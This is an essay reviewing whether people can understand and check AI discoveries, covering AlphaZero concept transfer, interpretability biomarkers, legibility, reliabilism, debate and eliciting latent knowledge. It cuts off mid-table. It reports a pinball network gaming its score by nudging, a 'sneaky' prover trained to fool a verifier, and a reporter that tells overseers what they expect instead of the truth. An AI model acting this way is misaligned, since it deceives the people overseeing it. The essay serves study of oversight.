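Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that McGinn and Chomsky have not shown that there are things people cannot understand. They do not claim that people can understand everything.

Vlerick points out that the same thing can often be represented in different ways. One creature might locate a point on a map by two coordinates, and another by dividing the map into smaller and smaller squares. Even if neither can think in the other's way, both can find the point equally precisely. So people might be able to understand every fact even if there are concepts they could never acquire. Similarly, a neural network might rely on features that mean nothing to anyone, while scientists find another explanation of the same facts. Their explanation may not always work as well, though. Roman numerals can represent the same whole numbers as ours, but they make long multiplication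 much harder.

He also objects that the pessimists consider only what a brain can do by itself, while scientists think with notation, instruments and one another. McGinn once observed that people are so bad at flying that they should not attempt it, and Vlerick replies that they fly in aeroplanes. Tools can change how people think as well as how much they can remember. On Vlerick's reading, Kant thought that human minds had to conceive of space and time as separate and absolute, but mathematics helped Einstein learn to think of them differently.

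To illustrate the danger of underestimating tools, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine in *The end of science?* that alien anthropologists visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that humans evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Our brains have hardly changed since then, but physics students now learn about it at university.

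This is a good answer to anyone who infers a limit directly from human biology, but tools do not always bring understanding. Vlerick himself discusses the philosopher Rellihan's example of a colour-blind man who learns from his wife which things are red. With her help he can sort red things from others, but he still does not see what she sees. Someone who relies on an AI to identify proteins with a certain property could be in the same position.

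Collaboration can also stretch the meaning of "understand". Boudry and colleagues say that physicists understand the discovery of the Higgs boson collectively, although none of them knows every detail. This seems fair, because each part of the experiment had someone who could explain it to the others. But if an AI can count as one of the collaborators, the claim becomes trivial. A team of ten people and an AI would "understand" whatever the AI understood, even if the people understood nothing. The reply is useful here only if tools and collaborators help some person grasp the explanation, or at least help several people together grasp all its parts and how they fit together.

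### Having a theory and grasping it

People can find a true theory that they cannot grasp. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn overlooks this possibility when he infers from how bewildering the relation between mind and brain is that people will never find the true theory of it. They might find the theory and still feel confused, as many physicists do about quantum mechanics.

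This is an effective reply to McGinn, but it offers little reassurance to people worried about AI, who may fear precisely that humans will have a true theory none of them can grasp. The size of the problem depends on what "grasp" means. Vlerick and Boudry use it to mean having an intuitive sense of what a theory describes, which is more than understanding requires.

Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one. But moving a shape in a new direction doubles its corners, so a square has 4, a cube 8 and a tesseract 16. Moving the cube also doubles its 12 edges, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new edge, so the tesseract has 32. Someone who follows this reasoning can work out that the five-dimensional version has 80 edges. Although she can't picture these shapes, she understands something about them because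 she can use the reasoning and extend it, which the clerk who calculates a model's next word by hand can't do with his calculation.

Boudry and colleagues add that intuition can improve with practice. Experts in quantum mechanics, for example, often sense that a result is wrong before they find the mistake. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that any limit to human understanding would make progress slower and harder but never quite stop it. This is a reasonable guess about physics so far, but progress could still become too slow for humans to reach some explanations in practice.

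### The comparison with animals

Nearly everyone who believes human understanding has a limit mentions animals. They argue that monkeys will never understand electrons, and humans are animals too, so there are probably things we will never understand. Boudry and colleagues reply that an adding machine can do only a few fixed operations, whereas a universal computer is more than a better adding machine because people can program it to do almost anything. If humans differ from monkeys in that way, we can't infer our own limits from theirs.

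The comparison with monkeys begs the question if it simply assumes that we are a little further along the same scale, but the comparison with computers assumes the opposite and needs evidence just as much. The best evidence for it is that people have gone from stone tools to quantum theory with almost the same brains, while monkeys have produced no science at all. Human understanding can evidently grow a very long way, but it is harder to judge from this record whether it can grow without limit. People remember the questions they answered, and if some truths are inconceivable, nobody would have noticed failing to grasp them.

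Boudry and colleagues think the pessimists have to show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring people any closer to solving it. That is a fair demand of McGinn, who claims to know that one particular problem is insoluble, but not of someone who says only that such problems may exist. Deutsch, who says there are no such problems, has as much to prove as McGinn.

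### Could anyone recognise such an explanation?

People can know that something is true without understanding why. It is much harder to know that an explanation exists and will always be beyond them. They may have failed to understand it so far because they lack a concept that someone will invent next year. McGinn himself calls a long history of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

Boudry and colleagues find McGinn's position paradoxical. To show that consciousness is beyond us, he would have to know what consciousness is like, what the human mind is like, and why they do not match, so he would already know a good deal about something he calls incomprehensible. The objection works against his detailed diagnosis, but not against everyone who thinks that something is beyond them. Someone blind from birth can have excellent evidence that other people perceive colours, because those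 people agree from across a room about which ball is red. She can learn this without knowing what red looks like. Similarly, people might have evidence that an AI used a concept they lacked, without being able to say what the concept was.

Even then, they would not know that they could never acquire it. Wolpert suggests asking our successors, including advanced AI, who may be able to say whether some truths are inconceivable to humans. If the AI answered yes, we could believe it only on trust. It might also be wrong, just as a teacher who has failed to explain something may conclude too quickly that the pupil cannot learn it.

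### What the practical worry needs

Most of the worry about AI would remain even if humans could in principle understand every true explanation, because the people who have to make a decision may not be able to understand the explanation in the time they have. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual drug for a patient who needs treatment this week, and a specialist would need three years to understand why the drug works. A human could understand the explanation eventually, but the patient's doctor has to decide without it.

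A field can also fall behind when every explanation is fairly easy to understand. If its researchers can absorb 5 new theories a year and AI systems produce 50, 45 go unread every year. After a decade, there would be a backlog of 450 theories that people could have understood. Researchers might use AI to learn faster, but others could use it to produce still more theories.

A limit in principle would change what people should do. If the obstacle is time, memory or a concept people haven't yet learned, it makes sense to pay for better teaching, clearer explanations and more researchers. If people could never learn the concept, the money would be better spent on testing the AI's claims. Nobody can currently tell whether a missing concept is one people could learn, so it seems sensible to try teaching first.

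## Can people learn what an AI has discovered?

A person has to know what a concept is before they can teach it. The makers of a neural network know how they trained it, but it may succeed because of some feature of the data that nobody has noticed or named. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, named this difficulty after the horse Clever Hans.

Clever Hans, a horse, impressed Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. He was watching for small involuntary movements that his questioners made when he reached the right number. Neural networks can also succeed by using cues that work only in the setting where they were trained and tested. One network scored better than human players at a computer version of pinball without using the flippers. It moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then kept nudging the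 table, so the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine ends the turn after a few strong nudges.

An "actually smart" Hans would succeed by using features that are real and hold across large amounts of data, but for which people have no concept. Scientists would then have accurate predictions but could not see why they were accurate or build their own theories from them. Boge points out that physicists struggled for a long time to arrive at ideas as strange as spin and entanglement, and that a network might depend on something just as strange.

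Boge doubts that present networks have concepts in the full sense, and calls what they have functional concept proxies. Roughly, a pattern inside a network is such a proxy if it has the effects a concept would have in one set of tasks but not in some others. In a study he discusses, researchers found units in an image-generating network that corresponded to trees, and when they switched these units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. But some units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Anyone with a concept of a bedroom knows that such smudges don't belong there, whereas the network had apparently learned only which patterns of pixels occur together.

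The problem does not depend entirely on whether this account of concepts is right, because Boge accepts that people could fail to understand what a network has discovered even if it has real concepts. He thinks the problem is worse when the network has only proxies, since a system with real concepts could probably teach them to us.

People may also see a discovery and fail to recognise it. Another of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that physicists trained to predict the position of a pendulum while forcing it to compress its data into three numbers. One number varied with the strength of the force pulling the pendulum back, another varied with the friction, and the third hardly varied. The physicists could see this because they already knew which quantities to plot the numbers against. If one had varied with a quantity that nobody had thought of, they would have had nothing to compare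 it with.

### Networks that can write

Boge was writing when language models were much weaker. He considered PaLM, a Google model from 2022 that could output its reasoning, and suspected that the published examples were unusually good. But he thought later systems might be able to teach people. Language models now write long, mostly coherent explanations of difficult subjects, so it is no longer generally true that networks cannot communicate what they have learned.

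The problem remains for networks that don't produce sentences. AlphaFold outputs protein structures, and a network that reads medical scans may output only a risk estimate. Researchers can have a language model describe another network's activations, but features that already have names are easier to describe.

A language model's explanation of its own answer may also come from textbooks. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, it described carrying the 1 but had used another method. People can still learn from such an explanation, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on how its author reached the conclusion. But if a model succeeds through a feature that no textbook mentions, a textbook explanation will leave out what people wanted to learn.

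People may also be able to learn a concept that has no word yet. Children learn what a dog is from examples, long before they could define one, and adults coin new words when they need them. So it seems best to test whether people do better on new cases after learning from a network, whether or not they can describe what they learned.

### Chess lessons for grandmasters

The most thorough test of this kind used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the program's activations for ideas that the best human players lacked, without specifying the ideas in advance.

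The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the other, so these positions probably depended on something the network learned late in training. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several it had rated worse, and recorded the network's activations after every move.

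They then looked for a set of weights, **v**, that would turn any list of activations, **z**, into a score for how strongly a position showed a concept. The score is the dot product **v** · **z**, which multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. They required that

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ > **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

at every step t, where **z**⁺ₜ comes from the preferred continuation and **z**⁻ₜ from a worse one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way.) Many sets of weights can satisfy this, so the researchers chose one that kept the weights small and mostly zero. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and may have missed any that do not.

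Many of the vectors would have been useless to a student, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn from them. For each vector, they collected positions that fitted it. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. When a vector represented a useful concept, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could bring it to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

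The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if, however many patterns they used, they could reconstruct it more accurately from those in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

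Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each had a different set of three or four, and nobody told them what the concepts were. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each round had four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

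| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

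There is some evidence of understanding as well as imitation. After seeing AlphaZero's continuation in another puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stopped a black knight from advancing and prepared a pawn move, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues found it harder to explain what the two puzzles had in common. They described the concept as a combination of familiar ideas that players would not normally use together, but said this might not capture all of it.

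The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. No grandmasters trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made this comparison for the student networks. The players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and one or two lucky answers can change a player's score a lot when the player sees only 12 puzzles.

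Across the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the variation in these changes implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still not due to chance, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

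The study is therefore fairly good evidence that experts can learn something from examples chosen by looking inside a network, and weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. It was also an easy case in some ways, because the participants were among the best players alive and AlphaZero could supply a reliable answer to every puzzle. A biologist who studies a network's predictions may have to wait years for an experiment to show which are right.

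### The network as a microscope

Interpretability researchers had discussed learning from networks in this way for years. In November 2019 Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described two of Chris Olah's ideas in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah was working on interpretability at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger cautions that this is his interpretation of Olah's views and may not match them exactly.

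One idea was to use a network as a microscope. Researchers would train a network to predict something, study what it had learned, and then act on their improved knowledge, rather than build a system that acts in the world itself. This appealed to Olah partly for safety, since people would keep making the decisions.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to learn from Pleiades, a network that another company, Prima Mente, had built to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains that the researchers expected the network to rely mainly on methyl groups, chemical tags on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. But it relied mainly on nine features that all varied with the length of the fragments.

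The researchers then built a much simpler model that used only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It had a 0.78 chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person, compared with 0.55 for a similar model that used only the tags. With so few people, the true figures could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.95 for the lengths and from 0.29 to 0.79 for the tags. Combining the lengths with the tags and a third kind of data raised the score to 0.84. The combined model did no better than guessing on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

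Goodfire notes that fragment length might reflect the disease or only how the samples were collected. Goodfire did not have to invent a concept to describe its finding, because cancer researchers already use fragment length. The network contributed a reason to try it on Alzheimer's.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, may have found something that needs a new concept. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from networks that process abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results. They tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later. That makes 604,185 combinations, of which about 30,000 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The researchers set a far stricter threshold, and 4,463 combinations involving 397 features passed it.

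Many of these were familiar to doctors. Calcium in the coronary arteries predicted heart attacks, for example, and signs of cirrhosis predicted liver cancer. But one feature of the scans, labelled I87 by the researchers, had no clinical name. It is a pattern around the liver and bile ducts, and it predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, including some from every group of diseases in the study. When the researchers repeated the test on three other groups of patients, 91, 93 and 73 of the 96 associations appeared again.

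I87 was most common in people whose gallbladder had been removed, but this did not explain its predictions. The researchers adjusted for age, smoking and other features related to each diagnosis, and 52 of the 96 associations remained. They suggest that the network may have learned a sign of disease that doctors have never recognised.

This is close to what Boge predicted, but it could still be a case of Clever Hans. All the patients had a scan because a doctor ordered one, and I87 might reflect something about their earlier treatment that nobody recorded. Such a cue could work in several hospitals and still reveal nothing about how disease develops. Both here and in the Alzheimer's study, the team that made the discovery also tested it, though on new patients. Other researchers could repeat the tests. They could also try the method Schut and colleagues used with the grandmasters, by showing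 radiologists scans in which I87 is strong or weak and testing whether they learn to recognise it in new ones.

Other attempts have been less successful. Some biologists hoped that networks trained on the activity of genes in single cells would reveal which genes control which. They looked at attention, which determines how much one gene affects the way the network processes another. But according to *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), attention mostly reflects which genes are active together. This doesn't establish that one gene controls the other, since a third can control both, and biologists can measure joint activity without a network.

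*From Observation to Insight* (2026) contrasts this work with more promising results from protein models. It calls the record mixed and argues that interpretability research is fundamentally limited because it is about the model and not the world. That limits what the methods can establish by themselves, but they can still suggest where to look, as Goodfire's did. This may be very useful to a scientist who has thousands of possible measurements and money for ten.

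### Alien abstractions

Olah's other idea was about how the ease of interpreting networks would change as they improved. The simplest models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are confusing because their abstractions are only half formed. Olah expected abstractions to become crisp and familiar as models approached human ability, then increasingly alien beyond that point. In the discussion that followed, these alien abstractions were still considered learnable. The hope was that they would be very useful to people who mastered them, though doing so would take more and more effort.

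Chess provides evidence for the middle of this curve. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts appeared during one fairly short period of training, around the time it was rapidly learning how to open a game. So a network can arrive at human ideas without copying humans, presumably because the ideas are useful in chess. But the study mainly looked for concepts people already had, so it could not show how many others AlphaZero used.

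In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which matter most for its strength. They conclude that the network drifts towards alien representations. But accuracy may instead fall simply because the deeper layers have to produce a move and drop information they no longer need, just as a player who has decided to take a pawn can stop thinking about the centre.

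Schut and colleagues also counted the independent directions in AlphaZero's activations. At one late layer, they found 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's own games, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for positions from human games. These counts are at best a rough measure of how many concepts each set of games contains, and they do not show how many concepts the two sets share.

The discoveries people have extracted so far are less alien than Olah's word suggests. The grandmasters learned new combinations of known ideas, and the Alzheimer's model relied on fragment length, which cancer researchers were already using. But these are also the discoveries people would find easiest to recognise. I87 may be more alien, or it may have an ordinary medical explanation.

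### The price of being understood

Researchers could try to avoid having to extract discoveries from inside a network by training AI systems to produce results that people can follow. In his 2026 essay *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter calls this quality "legibility". He distinguishes it from interpretability because people might see everything inside a network and still not understand its outputs. He worries that useful discoveries will go unused in a mass of output that no human institution can interpret or apply.

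Carter also thinks some loss of legibility may be unavoidable if AI is to make real breakthroughs. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. Twelve years later, AlphaZero was so strong that, in his view, a human partner added nothing. He expects that AI scientists will likewise come to do better without people. But in science, unlike in chess, people have to turn a discovery into a medicine or a material before it is useful, and Carter accepts that they need to understand at least part of it to do so.

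OpenAI measured the trade-off on school mathematics problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game between a strong model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a weaker one, the verifier, which estimates the chance that a solution is correct. The prover gets a higher reward when the verifier gives a high rating to a correct solution written in its "helpful" role or a wrong solution written in its "sneaky" role. Training alternates between the two models. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the helpful prover's solutions and rejecting wrong solutions from any sneaky prover of the same kind.

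The game is meant to address a problem with rewarding a model only for correct answers, which can make its solutions harder for people to judge. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from a model heavily optimised in this way as they did with a less optimised one. The game made solutions easier for both people and the verifier to judge, but the resulting model got fewer problems right than one trained only for correctness. OpenAI called this loss the legibility tax.

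Whether legibility is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how many errors people can catch. Suppose one model gets 95 answers in 100 right, but nobody can spot any of its 5 errors. A more legible model gets 92 right, but readers catch 5 of its 8 errors and never reject a correct answer. People would then accept 3 wrong answers instead of 5, and about 97 per cent of the answers they accepted would be right. A hospital should probably prefer the legible model. A laboratory that tests every suggestion would do better with the more accurate model, because its experiments will catch the errors and it gets 3 more correct answers.

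Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver purely to be correct, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answers. In principle this removes the legibility tax, because the translator cannot make a correct answer wrong. If the solver's answer is wrong, a good translation should make the mistake easier to find.

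A translation of this kind supports the solver's answer, but it doesn't necessarily show how the solver reached it. An auditor who suspects the solver of relying on a bad cue would need to see its actual reasoning, but someone who wants to learn mathematics usually wouldn't, as long as the rewritten argument is sound.

Readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. The three readable rules that Rudin described predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS, and a model with a few well-chosen inputs can do as well as a large one when the pattern in the data is simple. Making a system readable is likely to reduce its accuracy most when its advantage comes from many small interactions, or from a feature like I87 that has no name. Carter wants a "translation layer" between human and AI science, but that layer can only help with I87 once someone has worked out what the pattern is or taught radiologists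 to see it.

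## How can people judge an account they cannot follow?

Until somebody works out what I87 stands for, a doctor who wants to use it can only check how often its predictions come true. People who cannot follow the reasons for an AI's answer can likewise look at the system's record, test its suggestions another way, or have another AI argue against it. Mathematics is the easiest case, because a program like Lean can check every step of a proof. In other fields these checks are less dependable, and people cannot check some answers at all.

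### A record of success

Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a cup on the table without knowing how the retina works. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained this in the 1970s by saying that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the idea to computers and call the result computational reliabilism. On their view, researchers are justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation even though no human could go through its steps.

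Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, require people to have reasons for thinking a process reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons. First, researchers can verify that a program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. Second, they can compare the program with models that work differently, which philosophers call robustness analysis. Third, they can look at how well similar methods have worked. Fourth, they can ask experts whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

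In one example, researchers simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two models. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations and the travel between them. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second model's estimate of the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher because it left out the detailed pattern of contacts. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately. Two neural networks trained on the same faulty data may agree because both learned the same errors.

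Humphreys later raised a more serious objection, which *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer. Suppose a face-recognition program has nearly always identified the right suspect, then places an innocent person at a murder scene. The mistake hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks one error this bad can be enough to stop us calling the program reliable. Durán also discusses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had a good record on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

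Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the sources of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For instance, nobody had properly verified the old software for the new rocket's flight path. People should therefore decide in advance what would make them suspend or revise their confidence. This is sensible, but it supports much of Humphreys's point, since the success rate alone did not show that anything was missing.

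The difficulty of ruling out rare errors by testing also supports Humphreys. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, people can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 perfect tests, that means fewer than 1 error in 100. To show with the same confidence that a fatal error occurs less than once in a million uses, they would need about 3 million perfect tests, all under the conditions in which they will use the system.

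How good a record has to be depends on what people will do with the answer. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise computational reliabilism for setting no threshold, and argue that the threshold should vary with the moral stakes. They add that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. In one of their examples, a robot helps police search a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen displays "door, 100%", a new user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. The same output then produces reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable beliefs in the other.

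### Testing the idea and not its source

A chemist may get an idea from a dream and then test it in the laboratory. People who read her results don't need to know whether her dreams are reliable. Philosophers of science call getting the idea the context of discovery and testing it the context of justification. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does not harm science as long as scientists use neural networks only in the context of discovery.

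One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot geometrically, by lengths and volumes in the space around it, or algebraically, for example by a whole number called its signature. They suspected a connection but had no definite idea of what it was. When they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions, and found that three numbers mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope of a knot, and guessed a formula. A computer search turned up counterexamples, so they revised the formula to

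|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ(K) is the signature of knot K, vol(K) is the volume of the space around it, inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a constant. They then proved it. The proof does not mention the network, and would be just as good if the network had been wrong about every knot.

Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers found that three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities were relevant to aftershocks, but they could now test them directly without understanding how the network worked. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo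 later matched the network's score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers, which supports Duede's view that the network was mainly useful for suggesting what to investigate.

This approach requires a test that people can carry out and that does not depend on the AI. Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in itself, and gives protein structures as an example. It can take months to determine one structure in the laboratory, so biologists cannot do this for the 200 million that AlphaFold has predicted. For most of these, they can judge the prediction only by AlphaFold's record on other proteins. Similarly, a doctor who must treat a patient today usually cannot use a network's diagnosis only as a suggestion for later research.

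### Whom do scientists trust?

Scientists also rely on colleagues' results that they could not check themselves. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that large collaborations are possible only because researchers trust their colleagues' honesty as well as their skill. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls this the necessary trust view and distinguishes trust from mere reliance. A climber whose rope snaps may be disappointed but is not betrayed, because she relied on the rope rather than trusting it as she might a person.

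On this view, a scientist may use an instrument she does not understand because she trusts its builders, who understand it and can take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that an opaque AI has no such people behind it, since its developers do not fully understand it either. Her example of what can go wrong is a small, brightly coloured sticker that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. The classifiers labelled any picture containing the sticker as a toaster, and the researchers could only suggest why. Koskinen grants that computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but objects that it leaves out trust and responsibility.

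Jakob Ortmann replies in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if no one understands everything it has learned. Someone must have shown by experiment that the system is reliable for the purpose, and other scientists must be able to trust the people who tested it. His example is AlphaFold 2. Its best-known test was a competition in 2020, in which the organisers asked entrants to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Biologists who trust the result are trusting the organisers and the laboratories, who could explain what they did.

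Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen also overstates how common the problem is. Many models that scientists use are interpretable, and Peters agrees with Rudin that they can often replace opaque ones. Peters adds that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. For example, parents are often liable for damage their three-year-old does, even if they don't know why he did it. This comparison does not help much, because scientists need somebody who can vouch for a result, and parents who are liable for a child's actions cannot necessarily vouch for what the child says.

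Peters argues more convincingly that human minds are opaque too, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own work. Training, peer review and replication all check researchers from outside. Peters thinks developers and independent auditors can check AI systems in a similar way, though these checks may not yet be as thorough.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of control that Ratti distinguishes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A method meets the "tracking" condition if it responds to the standards of the field, and the "tracing" condition if some scientist can say how a result came about. Blind tests give biologists evidence that AlphaFold meets their standards of accuracy, but do not let anyone trace a particular prediction. Ortmann is right that people can reasonably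 rely on a system without being able to trace its results, but Koskinen is also right that something is missing when they do. This matters most when a prediction looks odd. A biologist could ask a human colleague what led to it, but if it came from AlphaFold, she can instead check the program's own confidence score or do the experiment.

### Two AIs and a judge

If people cannot question a system effectively, another AI might do it for them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one of them defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. The judge could not check every step, but the opponent needs to point out only one faulty step for the judge to concentrate on. Irving and colleagues hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. The method fails if a debater can build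 an argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the idea with 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. The researchers also tried AI models as judges.

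| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people, weighted vote | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped people more than the adviser did, but individual judges were still wrong in 42 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. That rise, from 51 per cent before the debate to 58 per cent after, could easily be due to chance. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance too, though it is reason enough not to assume that a weaker AI can replace the human judge.

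More worryingly, they found that when panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

Other experiments with debate have had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had strong opinions. After a debate, they were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate has helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

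Debate may also become less effective when people need it most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best against opponents of a given strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Debate can at best bring out what the debaters have learned. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on questions of opinion, models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. If this is also true for questions of fact, it will help the judge only when the model's beliefs are true. Two copies of the model in the earlier example, which learned only from medical books written before 1850, could debate the cause of cholera, but the copy arguing for contaminated water would have very little evidence to offer.

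### The diamond in the vault

A debate can fail because neither system has the right answer. Another problem arises when a system has the right answer but people cannot tell whether the system is telling them. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond.

An AI controls the doors and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and it can predict in detail what will happen there. People can see the vault only through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The picture would then look normal, though the AI's internal activity might contain the information that the diamond is gone.

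To get this information, the developers train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for correct answers in cases where they know what happened. They hope to get a direct translator, which reports what the AI's internal activity represents. But they may get a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

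| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
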